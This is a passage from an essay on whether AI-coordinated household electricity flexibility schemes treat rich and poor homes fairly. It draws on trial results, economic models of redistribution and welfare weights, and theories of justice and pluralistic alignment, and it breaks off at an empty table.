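In the first trial, both groups received requests to cut their electricity use at peak times, but only one received free electricity in return. The group that received only requests used 0.015 to 0.03 kWh less per peak half hour than non-participants, from a baseline of 0.25 kWh. The reward mostly led the other group to use more at other times, so their costs and emissions rose by 6 to 10 per cent.

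The automated trials were too small to support firm conclusions. The HeatSmart forecast extrapolates from 31 homes to half the heat pumps that Britain might have in 2030. The car owners in OptiCharge also got a cheaper off-peak rate than the comparison group, so some of their saving may have come from the discount. Even so, HeatSmart suggests that a household's costs can fall while the system's costs rise. The software saved its users money on a three-rate tariff, but their heat pumps drew more power between four and seven in the evening.

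Sunshine Saver was the only trial aimed at poorer households, and it had the most trouble with equipment. Forty per cent of the potential participants had no smart meter. Many homes lacked wifi, and the mobile dongles that EDF used instead were outdated, which cut the batteries off from the software. Costs fell more in homes with solar panels alone than in homes with solar panels and a battery. EDF R&D UK suggest a battery fault as one explanation. They also suggest that total demand may have risen because people stopped rationing their electricity. If so, a home that became warmer would be scored as a failure under any measure based only on lower consumption.

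### Automated car charging

The strongest evidence on AI coordinators comes from car owners. In *AI in Charge*, Metcalfe, Schein and colleagues studied a British tariff under which software schedules each car's charging around wholesale prices and the needs of the grid. They randomised the payments for joining to separate the tariff's effect from differences between people who like such tariffs and people who don't. Over more than a year, the tariff cut household demand at peak hours by 42 per cent.

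The tariff was Intelligent Octopus Go, and its software keeps to the battery level and departure time each driver sets, according to Transport + Energy's *AI managed EV charging could save 650 on bills* (2025). GB News reports that the participants had not used smart tariffs before and the average car owner could save £650. Drivers give up almost nothing for this saving, but only people with an electric car could get it.

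CrowdFlex, a NESO-led British programme, tested automated and manual responses in randomised trials. Transport + Energy (2026) reports that one partner, the charging company Ohme, turned chargers up or down in more than 400 events over 13 months, with up to 20,000 customers in a trial and a peak of almost 150 MW. Charlotte Johnson of the Centre for Sustainable Energy, which studied household experiences in the programme, concludes in NESO's *CrowdFlex innovation project announces final domestic flexibility trial results* that flexibility can be inclusive with the right support and protections. Car charging can't test this conclusion, because everyone who takes part already owns the most useful equipment.

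### Direct rewards and shared savings

Supporters of flexibility have a good reply to worries about who earns the rewards, which is that everyone's bill can fall if cars charge at night, because the country then needs fewer power stations and cables. This includes the household at number 4 on the invented street, which has nothing to switch off.

*Unlocking flexibility* (Russon and Wakelin, 2025) estimates that a household that takes part could save up to £375 a year in 2040, and that low-carbon flexibility of all kinds could save the whole system £9.6 billion to £16.7 billion a year by 2050. The projections are for different years, and the system-wide figure is not limited to households, so they don't show how much of each pound saved reaches people who don't take part.

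Actual savings from the Demand Flexibility Service are tiny by comparison. In the winter of 2024 to 2025, NESO paid providers £943,983 for the cuts they delivered, or 48p for each registered meter. NESO forecast that the service saved £483,000 compared with other ways to balance the grid, which is less than 2p for each household electricity meter in Britain. The service's cost has fallen, though, from £11.9 million the winter before to £1.2 million for more events, according to SmartestEnergy's *System operator highlights demand flexibility service success* (2025).

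Who receives a shared saving depends on whether and how suppliers pass it on. If they lower the price of each unit, households that use more save more. The richest fifth in the Spanish data use 17 per cent more electricity than the poorest fifth, so they would save 17 per cent more in euros. The poorest fifth would probably still save a larger share of their income.

People who stay on a flat price can also lose when others leave it. Suppose half of a supplier's customers cost £400 a year to serve, and the other half cost £600 because they use more at peak. A flat tariff charges everyone £500. If the cheaper half move to a time-of-use tariff and pay £400, the supplier must charge the rest £600. The total cost hasn't changed, but each customer who stayed pays £100 more and each who left pays £100 less. Those who stayed are better off only if those who left then change their behaviour enough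 to lower costs by more than £100 for each customer who stayed.

In Britain, people with equipment such as an electric car, heat pump, solar panels or battery are the most likely to switch to a time-of-use tariff. In Russon and Wakelin's survey of 2,095 adults, 28 per cent of people with such equipment were on one, compared with about 8 per cent of people without any. But many poorer households would also gain from switching, judging by the Spanish evidence, because they already use less electricity at peak times.

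### How an early advantage could grow

The gap between households could widen over time because rewards help people buy more equipment, frequent responses give software more to learn from, and people who get little from a scheme may leave it.

Equipment is the simplest case, because a household's gain at a single price is proportional to its flexibility. Suppose everyone spends the same share of that gain on equipment, and that this raises flexibility by 10 per cent a year. If the family at number 1 starts at 1 and the tenant at 0.1, they reach about 2.6 and 0.26 after ten years. The family is still ten times as flexible as the tenant, but its lead has grown from 0.9 to 2.3. If the tenant has to spend the payments on food instead, the family ends up 26 times as flexible. Batteries also come in whole units, so small payments may never buy one.

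This part of the loop is still only a calculation, because the trials measured electricity use and bills, not what people bought with their savings. The loop also has a limit, because EDF R&D UK expects the value of flexibility to fall as more households offer it. Lower rewards would slow the family's gains, but they would be worse for a tenant who buys a battery ten years later, having missed the higher early prices.

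The evidence is clearer that software learns more about responsive people. An estimate's typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so the error for a home with 100 recorded responses is a fifth of that for a home with four. In *Fairness as an Investment*, Chen and Xu (2026) estimated the price at which each household in a Norwegian experiment would start to respond. They dropped every household whose response to price was too weak to identify, which left 257. That is reasonable statistical practice, but an aggregator that did the same would plan its scheme around people who already respond.

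Beat the Peak+ offers a rare measurement of how many households leave. During the trial, 12 per cent of households that received free electricity dropped out, compared with 17 per cent of those that received only requests. The count includes people who left EDF altogether, and the trial did not compare rich with poor. Still, the result supports the idea that people stay longer when they get something for their effort.

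*Adaptive Participation Under Statically Equivalent Incentives in Distributed Demand Response Systems* (Shao, Inoue and colleagues, 2026) simulates five battery owners who choose whether to take part in a scheme, each learning only from the payments it has received. Owners receive an extra payment for joining while too few others have. The study compares two versions of this payment. Both pay the same amount to a lone participant and nothing once enough owners have joined, but the amounts differ in between. When the simulation started from a collapsed scheme, one version led to full participation in all 96 runs and the other in none.

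The difference disappeared when owners also learned what they would have earned by choosing otherwise. A household that left after a few poor payments doesn't learn this, so it may stay away even after the scheme has improved. Five simulated batteries are weak evidence about real homes, but the result shows that an aggregator can't judge a payment rule only by how it works once everyone has joined.

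### How a price changes the next model's data

Software also learns from behaviour that its own earlier decisions have changed. Machine-learning researchers call this *performative prediction*. With electricity prices it works as follows:

1. A model learns from last winter's readings how far demand falls when the price rises.
2. The operator uses the model to set tonight's price.
3. People react, so tonight's readings differ from those that another price would have produced.
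4. The next model learns from tonight's readings.

The aggregator's forecasts affect the data used to make later forecasts, which breaks an assumption behind most forecasting, that future data will come from the same source as past data. For example, the couple at number 2 would accept a cold evening for £6, but the aggregator has only ever offered £3.20. The record therefore contains only refusals, the next model predicts another refusal, and the aggregator has no reason to test a higher offer.

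Cavraro, Bernstein and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Demand Response Under Stochastic, Price-Dependent User Behavior*, put this into a formula. Let *x* be a temporary surcharge on the normal price. The flexible demand that remains is random, but its average is

average flexible demand = δ − βx

where δ is the flexible demand before the surcharge and β is the number of kilowatts that people cut for each extra penny. The operator doesn't know β and may guess it badly. Suppose it needs a cut of 4 kW and believes β is 2 when it is really 1. It adds 2p and gets only 2 kW. Cavraro and colleagues' method measures total demand after each change and keeps adjusting the price, which in this case would rise towards 4p. They prove that the method is stable and comes close to the best price even with a poor estimate of β, and they confirm this in simulations.

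The method can reach its target without knowing who gave up what, because it needs to measure only the total. It can also charge neighbourhoods differently. One of its aims is to keep surcharges small, by penalising their squares. If that were the only aim, and two neighbourhoods cut 2 kW and 1 kW per penny, the cheapest way to save 10 kW would be a surcharge of 4p in the first and 2p in the second. The more responsive neighbourhood pays the higher price. If its residents respond because they are short of money, the formula makes electricity dearest for them. (The full objective also includes the utility's costs, which can push the other way.)

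Field trials show that prices can change behaviour enough to make a forecast wrong. In *Herding from uncoordinated smart charging of EVs*, Samende, Snape and Stewart (2025) used a British field trial to show that cars which schedule their charging by the same price signal can together create a new peak. A model trained on data from before the cars arrived would predict low demand in those hours. In the FLASH trials, GoElectricFlex similarly reduced car charging in the early evening but created a peak in the early morning. These trials measured how prices affect behaviour. It is still only a prediction that a model will learn from the changed behaviour and treat rich and poor homes more unequally as a result.

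### When fair treatment raises profit

If neglected customers become less useful, an aggregator might earn more by treating them better. Chen and Xu ask when this would happen. In their model, each home has a participation state *S* that depends on how often the aggregator has used it:

next S = βS + ρD

*D* is the energy the home supplies now, ρ is how much that supply adds to its engagement, and β is how much of its past engagement lasts. Here β is unrelated to price response. The energy a home can offer next time rises with *S*, but each increase in *S* adds less than the last.

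That curve makes it worthwhile to spread requests across homes. In Chen and Xu's simulation, a home with state *S* offers a share 1 − e^(−6S) of its maximum. If one home has a state of 0.3 and another 0.1, they offer 83 and 45 per cent, which together equal 1.29 homes offering their maximum. If both have a state of 0.2, they offer 70 per cent each, which equals 1.40 homes. An aggregator that always calls the cheapest homes first will let the others disengage and have less to sell when prices spike.

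Chen and Xu's fairness rule limits the gap between the most-used and least-used home to a fraction of what it would be if the aggregator pursued only immediate profit. A strict limit can waste energy. For example, if the least-used home can supply only 1 kWh and the permitted gap is 1 kWh, no home may supply more than 2 kWh, even if some could supply 5 and the buyer wants that much. Chen and Xu therefore prefer a version that relaxes the limit just enough to keep total sales unchanged, and they prove that it never earns less than the strict rule in the same circumstances.

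Whether this pays depends on the next event. Suppose the aggregator moves 1 kWh from a home that costs 3 kroner per kWh to one that costs 8, so it loses 5 kroner today. Next time, the more expensive home can offer 0.7 kWh more and the cheaper home 0.2 kWh less, a net gain of 0.5 kWh. This change adds another 5 kroner to the aggregator's costs (0.7 × 8 − 0.2 × 3). The aggregator breaks even if the next event pays 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20 kroner per kWh and the buyer wants all the extra energy. Fairness therefore makes money in shortages and loses money if the next event is small or the price is low.

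Chen and Xu simulated 225 events with the 257 Norwegian households and found that moderate fairness raised long-run profit. Moving much closer to equal use lowered profit, and under the strict rule could leave the aggregator worse off than with no rule. Inequality in how much each home supplied, measured by the Gini index (0 is perfect equality), fell from 0.36–0.38 to about 0.25 near equal use. When they weakened the effect of past participation, the extra profit shrank, and strong fairness became unprofitable even with the relaxed limit.

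The business case depends on whether being called makes people more willing to respond. In the Norwegian data, households that had responded more in the recent past cut more in later events, with diminishing returns. But a household with an electric car will respond strongly both times, whether or not the first event changed its attitude. The curve in the simulation comes from the roughly 54 households that fitted the model best. Chen and Xu multiplied wholesale prices by about 40 to bring them up to what households would accept. This matters because high prices decide whether fairness is profitable in their model. Before relying on this result, an aggregator would need to call some randomly chosen homes more often and see whether they stay and respond more.

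In the model, fairness also means equal use. This works for batteries, which Chen and Xu had in mind, because a home with an idle battery misses out on income. It works much less well for the tenant, who has more cold evenings when called more often. The modelled aggregator pays each home only enough to make it respond, so spreading the calls gives poorer households more payments but leaves them no better off once the burden of responding is counted.

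## Whether it is unjust to count people by their response

Unequal gains are not automatically unjust. Pesch and van Uffelen (2026) point out in *Solving the puzzle of justice* that researchers can measure who gains and who loses, but calling the difference wrong takes a moral argument. There is also a serious argument that a coordinator does nothing wrong when it gives the most weight to the homes that respond most.

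### What prices convey

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that knowledge of people's circumstances is scattered among them, and that prices let others act on it without anyone having to collect it. Suppose the family at number 1 has a hospital appointment early tomorrow and needs its car fully charged tonight. It refuses £1 per kilowatt-hour to delay charging but would accept £5. The aggregator can let the car charge without knowing about the appointment. If it ignored such responses, it would delay the wrong cars.

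A person's response depends on their means as well as on how much they want something. *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms* (Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers, 2023) recounts the economist Martin Weitzman's 1977 finding that a free, random allocation can beat competitive pricing when willingness to pay is a poor measure of people's needs.

It takes a lot of inequality before giving a good to whoever would pay more does worse than a coin toss. It did better when households A and B wanted an hour of heating equally on average and a pound was worth three times as much to B. Now suppose B's home is draughty, so B's want varies between 0 and 20 while A's still varies between 0 and 10, and a pound is worth five times as much to B. The coin toss now produces an average of 7.5 units of wellbeing an hour, and giving the hour to whoever would pay more produces 7.4. Hayek's argument is therefore sound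 for most goods and most people, and weakest where the people with the greatest need have very little money.

### Lower costs and fair pay

Flexible homes also save money for everyone, and it seems fair to pay people for what they supply. On the invented street, every household received £1 for each kilowatt-hour it sold. Sovacool and colleagues describe another argument based on incentives. If fairness means equal access to a scheme, people may produce more and so create more opportunities, while redistributing the proceeds afterwards could discourage them. The counterargument is that an economy also becomes less productive when its least advantaged members carry too much of the burden.

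Paying for supply is a better rule than paying for discomfort. One could object that the tenant deserves more per kilowatt-hour than the family at number 1, because the tenant sat in the cold and the family noticed nothing. But the family had already paid for a battery. Paying for discomfort would give nobody a reason to buy one, and the people who got coldest would earn the most.

That rule doesn't explain why the couple at number 2 stayed warm. They supplied nothing and saved nobody any money. They were protected because they overrode the software, which doesn't give them a better claim to heat than the tenant. A coordinator can pay people in proportion to what they supply without letting their responses decide who goes cold.

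The savings argument has a limit too. Rawls's principle requires the greatest benefit to the least advantaged, so it isn't enough by itself that number 4 saves a few pence compared with having no scheme. If another way of sharing the savings would leave number 4 better off and still persuade enough battery owners to join, the principle favours that arrangement.

### Comparing one person's loss with another's

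The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation can establish how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. On his view, saying that a cold evening is worse for the tenant than for the couple is a value judgement. A coordinator can observe money, and many economists have preferred to add up monetary gains and losses instead. Under the *Kaldor–Hicks criterion*, a change counts as an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do.

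But adding up money does not avoid the comparison, because it implicitly weights each person by 1/λ. In an early version of a paper on inequality and market design, Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2018) note that under the standard model a designer must select the same division of gains as Kaldor–Hicks, although many others are possible. Their own model lets the designer choose among them. In it, the value of giving someone a pound can be society's judgement about that person, so nobody has to infer it from the person's state of mind. Robbins's argument doesn't rule this out, since he objected only to calling such judgements scientific.

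A rough estimate of λ, the value of an extra pound to a household, is often good enough. Household A would pay £3 for the hour of heating and household B £2, so B should get it if a pound is worth more than one and a half times as much to B as to A. B has a third of A's income, so a pound is worth three times as much to B if λ is inversely proportional to income, and about 1.7 times as much if λ is inversely proportional to the square root of income. B should get the hour in either case.

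Close cases are harder to judge. The couple are retired and may feel the cold more than the tenant does, but nobody on the street could say confidently who would suffer more. That uncertainty is a reason to share the cold evenings between the couple and the tenant, and it doesn't support a rule that gives them all to the tenant.

### Whether cash would be better

Many economists would accept all this and still not change the coordinator. They would say that if the tenant is poor, the government should send money, because a coordinator that turns down cheap flexibility wastes resources that could have paid for help. The best-known support for this view is a theorem that Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1976. If people differ only in how much they can earn, and their taste for goods doesn't depend on how much they work, a well-designed income tax can do all the redistribution,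 and changing the prices of particular goods adds nothing.

An aggregator can't set income tax, and often doesn't know who is poor. *Redistribution Through Markets* (Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour, 2021) examines what the designer of a single market should do in that position. In the model, only the people trading know how much they each value the good and how much they value money. The designer aims to maximize total wellbeing, but everyone must be willing to trade at the prices on offer. If one side of the market is poorer, the best design sets a gap between what buyers pay and what sellers receive, and gives the proceeds to the poorer side in equal payments. If inequality within one side is large and people's behaviour reveals it, a controlled price with rationing can do better than a free market.

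Households are the sellers of flexibility. The Becker Friedman Institute explains in its summary of the research that sellers who are desperate for cash accept low prices, which pulls down the market price. Suppose 100 households could each cut their use by one kilowatt-hour, at minimum prices spread evenly between zero and £10, and the network needs ten kilowatt-hours. At the market price of £1, the ten households with the lowest minimum prices sell. If the network offers £2 instead, twenty households want to sell and a lottery picks ten. The network pays £10 more, but the households gain only £5 more. The other £5 is lost because the lottery sometimes picks households that mind the cut more.

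| How the network spends an extra £10 | Added wellbeing if the twenty cheapest homes are poor |
|---|---|
| Higher price and a lottery | 15 |
| Equal cash for all 100 homes | 14 |
| Cash for the twenty poor homes only | 30 |

The table assumes that a pound is worth 3 units to the twenty cheapest homes and 1 unit to the rest. The lottery does slightly better if the network can't tell who is poor, because only people who need money badly come forward at £2. If the network can identify them, cash is twice as good.

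But a home may sell cheaply because it has a battery, in which case its low price is no sign of poverty. If the twenty cheapest homes were battery owners to whom a pound was worth 1 unit, the lottery would add only 5 units, while cash for everyone would add at least 10. And if sellers of flexibility are richer on average than the bill payers who fund them, the paper's logic instead favours paying sellers somewhat less and returning the difference to all customers. A higher price for flexibility is therefore a poor way to help the tenant unless the scheme can treat homes with and without batteries differently.

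Akbarpour and colleagues study goods that a public body hands out, such as housing, when it can observe a label like "low income" but not each person's full situation. Handing out the lowest quality free to the people in a labelled group who would pay least is best under two conditions:

- A pound given to an average member of the group does more good than a pound of revenue, and the designer can't simply send the group cash.
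- Everyone in the group wants the good enough to pay something for it.

Winter heating plausibly meets the second condition. In a worked example by Akbarpour and colleagues, everyone in the group would pay between £1 and £2 for the best quality, and the designer values a pound equally for all of them. Free provision for the whole group is then best once the designer values a pound held by the group a third more than a pound of revenue. If the designer can send the group cash, free provision for everyone is never best. Some rationing can still help when low willingness to pay strongly indicates need, but in the same example it covers at most about a fifth of the goods. Akbarpour and colleagues think markets are best in many settings, and perhaps most.

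What if the government could also set the income tax as well as possible? Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design*, extend the Atkinson–Stiglitz theorem to people who differ in what they want as well as in what they can earn. Prices of goods should then be left alone if three further conditions hold:

- What people want does not affect how much an extra pound is worth to them.
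- Society's concern for people depends only on what they can earn, and not on what they want or need.
- What people want is statistically unrelated to what they can earn.

If any of these conditions fails, the income tax alone is no longer enough. Heating breaks the first. Someone with a lung condition spends more on heat than a healthy person on the same wage, so they have less left for food and a pound is worth more to them. An income tax treats the two people alike, but their energy use differs. The best policy in the model subsidises the first units that people buy and taxes high consumption. A small subsidy helps people with pressing needs a great deal and leads others to use only slightly too much. Because the model is simplified, with only two levels of earning ability, one of them zero, it shows that the "cash only" argument can fail but not how large a subsidy should be.

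*Market design response to the energy crisis* (2023) applies similar reasoning to household bills. It proposes a capped price for energy use up to a threshold and a higher price beyond it. The threshold would depend on what the government can observe about each home. Vulnerable people could cut their use to the threshold, and richer people who preferred not to would cross-subsidise them. What the government can observe matters a great deal, because a person who depends on medical equipment cannot cut down to a threshold set for someone in good health.

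Cash is the better remedy when somebody can identify the people who need it and pay them. But even a perfect payment would not change the override rule. With more money, the tenant might start to override the software, which would then select another household that doesn't.

### Unequal gains when nobody loses

Defenders also reply to complaints about distribution that the family earned £20.80, the tenant agreed to earn £3.20, and nobody had to join. Taking money from the family would make the street more equal without helping anyone. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, and few people consider it an improvement.

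However, a scheme that benefits everyone can usually divide its benefits in many ways. In the most unequal case of Chen and colleagues' pricing example, the less flexible home gained 0.5p, the more flexible one 12.5p and the aggregator 32p. If 4p of the aggregator's profit went to the less flexible home, that home's gain would be nine times as large, and everyone would still be better off than without the scheme. An unequal gain can be challenged as unfair when a workable alternative would give more to the person with the least. Whether an alternative is workable depends on costs that this small example leaves out, such as the aggregator's staff and software.

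The claim that nobody is worse off also has to be true. Sovacool and colleagues describe an older idea of justice, which Adam Smith called *commutative justice*, that requires people not to harm others or their property or reputation. When well-placed customers leave a flat tariff and the price rises for those who stay, number 4 has a stronger complaint than someone who only missed out on a reward. The tenant's case falls between these two, because the tenant joined voluntarily but could less easily refuse the money than the couple could.

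Dworczak and colleagues suggest a precise meaning for the complaint that markets exploit people. As inequality grows, the market price moves against those who need money most, and other people keep more of the gains from each trade. The researchers would change how the price forms, and don't call for a ban on such markets. The tenant may not want a ban on selling flexibility, since it would keep the room warm but take away the £3.20.

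### Medical need and care work read as inflexibility

A coordinator that scores people by their response treats the home with the oxygen concentrator the same as the one with the hot tub. Sovacool and colleagues cite studies of deaths during blackouts among people with heart disease, diabetes or respiratory disease whose medical devices stopped working. The score therefore leaves out the most important fact about the first home, which is that someone there could die if the concentrator loses power.

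The error with care work is less dangerous but probably more common. A parent who cooks, bathes two children and washes their clothes between five and eight in the evening looks the same in the records as someone who ignores every message. If the aggregator offers the parent nothing because the home is "unresponsive", it treats work that society depends on as a failure to cooperate.

Extra money alone may not put this right. *Problematising energy justice* (Wood, 2023) draws on the philosopher Nancy Fraser, who described how welfare payments to single mothers lowered their standing. Because people did not recognise care as work, they saw the mothers as "getting something for nothing". Fraser concluded that redistribution can't succeed without recognition. A bill credit for "inflexible households" could lower the parent's standing in the same way. Pesch and van Uffelen describe a related problem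 among residents near a wind farm. Compensation can settle a complaint that they get nothing for living there, but residents who feel that nobody took their arguments seriously will experience the same money as a bribe.

People have to give up some privacy before a coordinator can take their circumstances into account. Some would rather have a low flexibility score than tell an energy company about an illness. The coordinator could ask for less private information by accepting a simple statement that a load is essential, but then some people would claim this for loads that aren't, such as hot tubs.

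### Who agreed to the weights

The tenant presumably accepted terms and conditions when joining the scheme. Those terms could hardly have included the rule that homes that never complain lose their heat first, because it emerged from last winter's records and nobody wrote it down. By joining, the tenant did not agree to a weight that did not yet exist.

Philosophers sometimes ask what people would agree to if they didn't know their own position. Harsanyi concluded that they would weight everyone equally, while Rawls imagined a similar choice and expected them to protect the worst-off. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) attributes the difference to assumptions about risk, rationality and how to compare people, so ignorance of one's position does not settle the weights by itself. It does rule out some weights, however. A person who might turn out to be any of the four households could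 well accept higher payments for batteries, since these lower everyone's costs, but it is hard to see why that person would accept a rule that protects whoever pressed a button most often last year.

Problems of procedure, recognition and distribution can also cause one another, which Wood thinks much of the energy justice literature has neglected. The tenant works evenings and can't attend the aggregator's consultation, so nobody tells the company that users who stay silent may not be comfortable. The software keeps turning down the tenant's heater, and the tenant stays in the same flat and the same job, which leaves no time for consultations. Fixing only the payment would leave the rest of this loop in place.

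### Capabilities and the need for energy

Under Sen's capabilities approach, the coordinator would instead count what electricity lets people do, such as keeping warm, cooking, washing and studying. People differ in how much electricity they need to do the same things. Suppose the tenant's flat loses heat twice as fast as the couple's. Two kilowatts keep the couple at 19 °C, but the tenant needs four. Equal rations of power or money would therefore leave the two households unequal in warmth.

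This approach avoids some of the difficulty of comparing satisfaction. A coordinator can measure whether each room is warm enough for its occupants to be safe without knowing whether the tenant or the couple suffers more at 15 °C. The approach also gives a reason to treat the oxygen concentrator and the hot tub differently, whereas economic models usually attribute demand for both to "taste". On the capabilities view, breathing is part of any acceptable human life, unlike using a hot tub, so society's concern for a person should depend partly on what they need. That violates the second of Doligalski and colleagues' conditions for leaving prices alone.

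The approach offers much less guidance about people who already have enough. Pesch and van Uffelen follow the ethicist Ingrid Robeyns, who calls it a flexible framework for thinking about wellbeing and not a complete theory of justice. It sets minimum conditions but does not settle whether £20.80 for the family and £3.20 for the tenant is a fair split once every room is warm. It also gives no clear answer when two rooms are at 15 °C and there is enough power to heat only one.

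### The case against the tenets

Wood, van Uffelen and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthening the foundations of energy justice scholarship*, argue that the three tenets of energy justice aren't enough to identify injustices and show how law and policy should respond, although some supporters of energy justice have claimed they are. "Procedural justice" might mean elected government to one person and local control of the network to another. The tenets also aren't ranked. If the four households voted three to one that the tenant's heater should always go first, the vote might satisfy a demand for fair procedure but would still produce an unfair distribution. Researchers who use the tenets to declare such a case unjust are relying on their own moral views, which readers can't examine.

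Wood and colleagues add that some conflicts are about interests, and people may use the language of justice to pursue their own interests. A battery owner could call any limit on payments a "distributive injustice". Under the tenets, this complaint would fall into the same category as the tenant's cold room.

Pesch and van Uffelen compare the tenets to musical genres, which sort records without showing which are good. They describe some researchers as wanting precise indicators, so that governments can measure how well a person fares with regard to justice. Philosophers object that an indicator already contains a judgement about what is fair, and that policymakers may adopt the number without noticing the judgement. For example, the share of rooms below 18 °C is easy to measure, but someone has to argue that 18 °C is the right threshold and that falling below it matters more than a high bill.

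Wood and colleagues would keep the tenets, but they ask researchers to state and defend their moral assumptions, and to separate the general concept of, say, fair distribution from particular conceptions of it, such as equality, priority for the worst-off or enough for everyone. Pesch and van Uffelen doubt that any single framework will rank every claim, because the energy system and people's values are both changing. They would have social scientists map the inequalities, philosophers clarify the standards, and public deliberation weigh the results. They also warn against relying only on the injustices that people report, since surveys of these may leave out future generations, animals and marginalised groups.

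These replies clarify the disagreement but don't resolve it. In the street example, though, most of the candidate standards, including equality, priority for the worst-off and a minimum for everyone, count against a rule that always turns down the same poor tenant's heater. The standards differ on payments. An egalitarian would object to the gap between £20.80 and £3.20, but someone who cares only about a minimum would not.

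### What the three kinds of pluralism leave open

Pluralistic alignment has the same gap. An Overton-pluralistic coordinator would present every reasonable plan for the evening: delay the cars, rotate the heating cuts, or pay the couple more. But it would still have to choose one to carry out. A steerable coordinator could follow every household's instructions only until the power ran short.

Distributional pluralism comes closest to giving people weights. The coordinator could follow each plan on a share of evenings that matches its support, which would give each home an equal say over time if every home answered the developers' survey. Suppose 20 homes out of 100 have electric cars and want heaters turned down first, while the other 80 want car charging delayed. If half the car owners and a tenth of the others answer, the developers get ten answers for turning down heaters and eight for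 delaying charging. A coordinator that matched these answers would turn down heaters first on 56 per cent of evenings, although only 20 per cent of homes want that.

Even a perfect sample would not settle whom to count or how much weight to give each person. A survey of homes gives a family of six the same weight as someone living alone, and a survey of account holders leaves out tenants whose landlord pays the bill. Like pooled comparisons, distributional pluralism also ignores how much each person stands to lose. Neuman argues more generally that a system trained to win the approval of a group of raters is aligned with that procedure, which may or may not be just. He treats preferences as evidence about what a system should do, but not as the final standard.

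According to MINT Research's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov (2025) raise the same doubt about the main training methods: crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow written principles. They argue that where reasonable people disagree about morality, none of the three gives enough reason to think the system's answers are right, or makes it legitimate to impose them.

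### Claims instead of preferences

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, think alignment research often starts from the wrong question. Two common answers are that an AI system should do what its user intends and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They object that both give too little guidance to a system that serves several parties. An instruction to be helpful, for example, doesn't settle whom the street's coordinator should help. They also object that neither answer offers the right kind of justification, one that the people affected could accept despite their different values. They propose that AI systems should follow principles that come from a process that treats everybody's claims fairly.

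A *claim* in this sense is a reason why something is owed to a particular person. The tenant has a claim to a safe temperature whether or not the tenant ever presses a button, and the family has a claim to the payment it was promised. The couple's habit of overriding the software may be evidence of a claim if one of them is ill, but it isn't itself a claim.

Claims can differ in strength, which brings back the question of weights. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk, discusses the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and argues for some randomness in algorithmic decisions. Suppose that each evening the coordinator must turn down either the tenant's heating or the couple's, and the tenant's claim to warmth is twice as strong. A weighted lottery would, on average, keep the tenant warm on two evenings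 in three and the couple on the other. Always protecting the tenant would do more good, but it would treat the couple's claim as if it didn't exist. When a cold room could kill someone, a lottery would be reckless, and the loss of fairness from always protecting that person is clearly worth accepting.

A fair process can still produce a bad principle, so some limits on the result seem necessary. In a separate essay, Gabriel argues that egalitarian norms of justice apply to AI systems that help run society's main institutions, and that such systems must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and produce fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off. An electricity network is plausibly one of these institutions, since nobody can easily opt out of it.

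Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach a similar position from their criticism of preferences. They argue that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, and that a preference therefore carries less information than the reasons behind it. "I would rather be warm" could express a medical need, a habit or a liking for wearing T-shirts in winter, and a coordinator should treat these differently. They want an AI system to meet standards that suit its social role, and that everyone with a stake in it has negotiated and agreed, instead of maximising preferences. A hospital triage nurse works to standards of this kind and doesn't ask patients how much they would pay to be seen first. Standards for an energy coordinator might forbid it to use past complaints when it decides whose heating to cut.

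Agreeing on a new standard is the hard part, because the couple do well under the present rule and could refuse any standard that puts their own heating at risk. If every household must consent, their refusal keeps the present rule in force, and the tenant's room stays cold while the talks continue.

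## Changing the weights, the budgets or the ownership of equipment

An aggregator can change its rules without the couple's consent, and a regulator can force it to. The aggregator could give more weight to a poorer household's losses, give every household the same budget to bid with, or put batteries in homes that lack them. Some of these changes would not make the tenant's room any warmer.

### Weights that rise as income falls

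The most direct remedy is to multiply each household's gains and losses in money by an explicit welfare weight:

weight = (reference income / household income)^η

The reference income is usually the median, and η (eta) sets how quickly the weight falls as income rises. If η is zero, every pound counts equally. If η is one, a pound counts three times as much for a household with a third of the income. This weighting exactly cancels the advantage that income gives under a willingness-to-pay rule, as long as λ is inversely proportional to income. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, uses an η of 1.3.

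Households A and B have incomes of £60,000 and £20,000. With a reference income of £30,000 and an η of 1.3, A's weight is 0.41 and B's is 1.69. A would pay £3 for the spare hour of heating and B would pay £2. Multiplying these amounts by the weights gives 1.2 for A and 3.4 for B, so B gets the hour. B would get it at any η above 0.37.

But a coordinator rarely knows anyone's income. If it used the average of the two incomes, £40,000, for both households, their weights would be equal and the hour would go back to A. It could ask for proof of income, but some people would decline to join rather than provide it.

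Even with perfect data, a welfare weight may not keep the tenant warm. The couple would need £6 to accept a cold evening and the tenant would need £2, and the tenant has a third of the couple's income. If the aggregator imposes a cut without paying for it, the tenant's £2 loss counts as £8.30 on the couple's scale, so the software turns down the couple's heating. If the aggregator pays, it can buy the tenant's cold evening for £3.20. That leaves the tenant £1.20 better off, which the weight turns into a gain of £5. Buying the couple's evening for £6 costs £2.80 more and leaves them no better off. The software therefore turns down the tenant's heater, because the weight applies to the payment as well as to the cold.

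### Max-min and Nash welfare

A coordinator can avoid using incomes by changing how it combines people's gains. A *max-min* rule picks the plan that makes the smallest gain of any household as large as possible. *Nash welfare* ranks plans by the product of everyone's gains.

Li, Motoki and Zhang (2024), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Energy Resource Allocations*, put both rules on one scale with the ordinary sum. Their aggregator buys energy for a group and maximises

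Σ sᵢ^(1−α) / (1−α)

where *sᵢ* is household *i*'s surplus, meaning the value of its energy minus what it pays. At an α of 0 this is the plain sum. At 1 the formula is undefined, so they use the sum of logarithms, which ranks plans as Nash welfare does. As α grows without limit, the best plan approaches the max-min plan.

Suppose the coordinator has ten hours of heating to divide between A and B, and each hour is worth £3 to A and £2 to B.

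| Rule | Hours for A and B | Gains for A and B | Total gain | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
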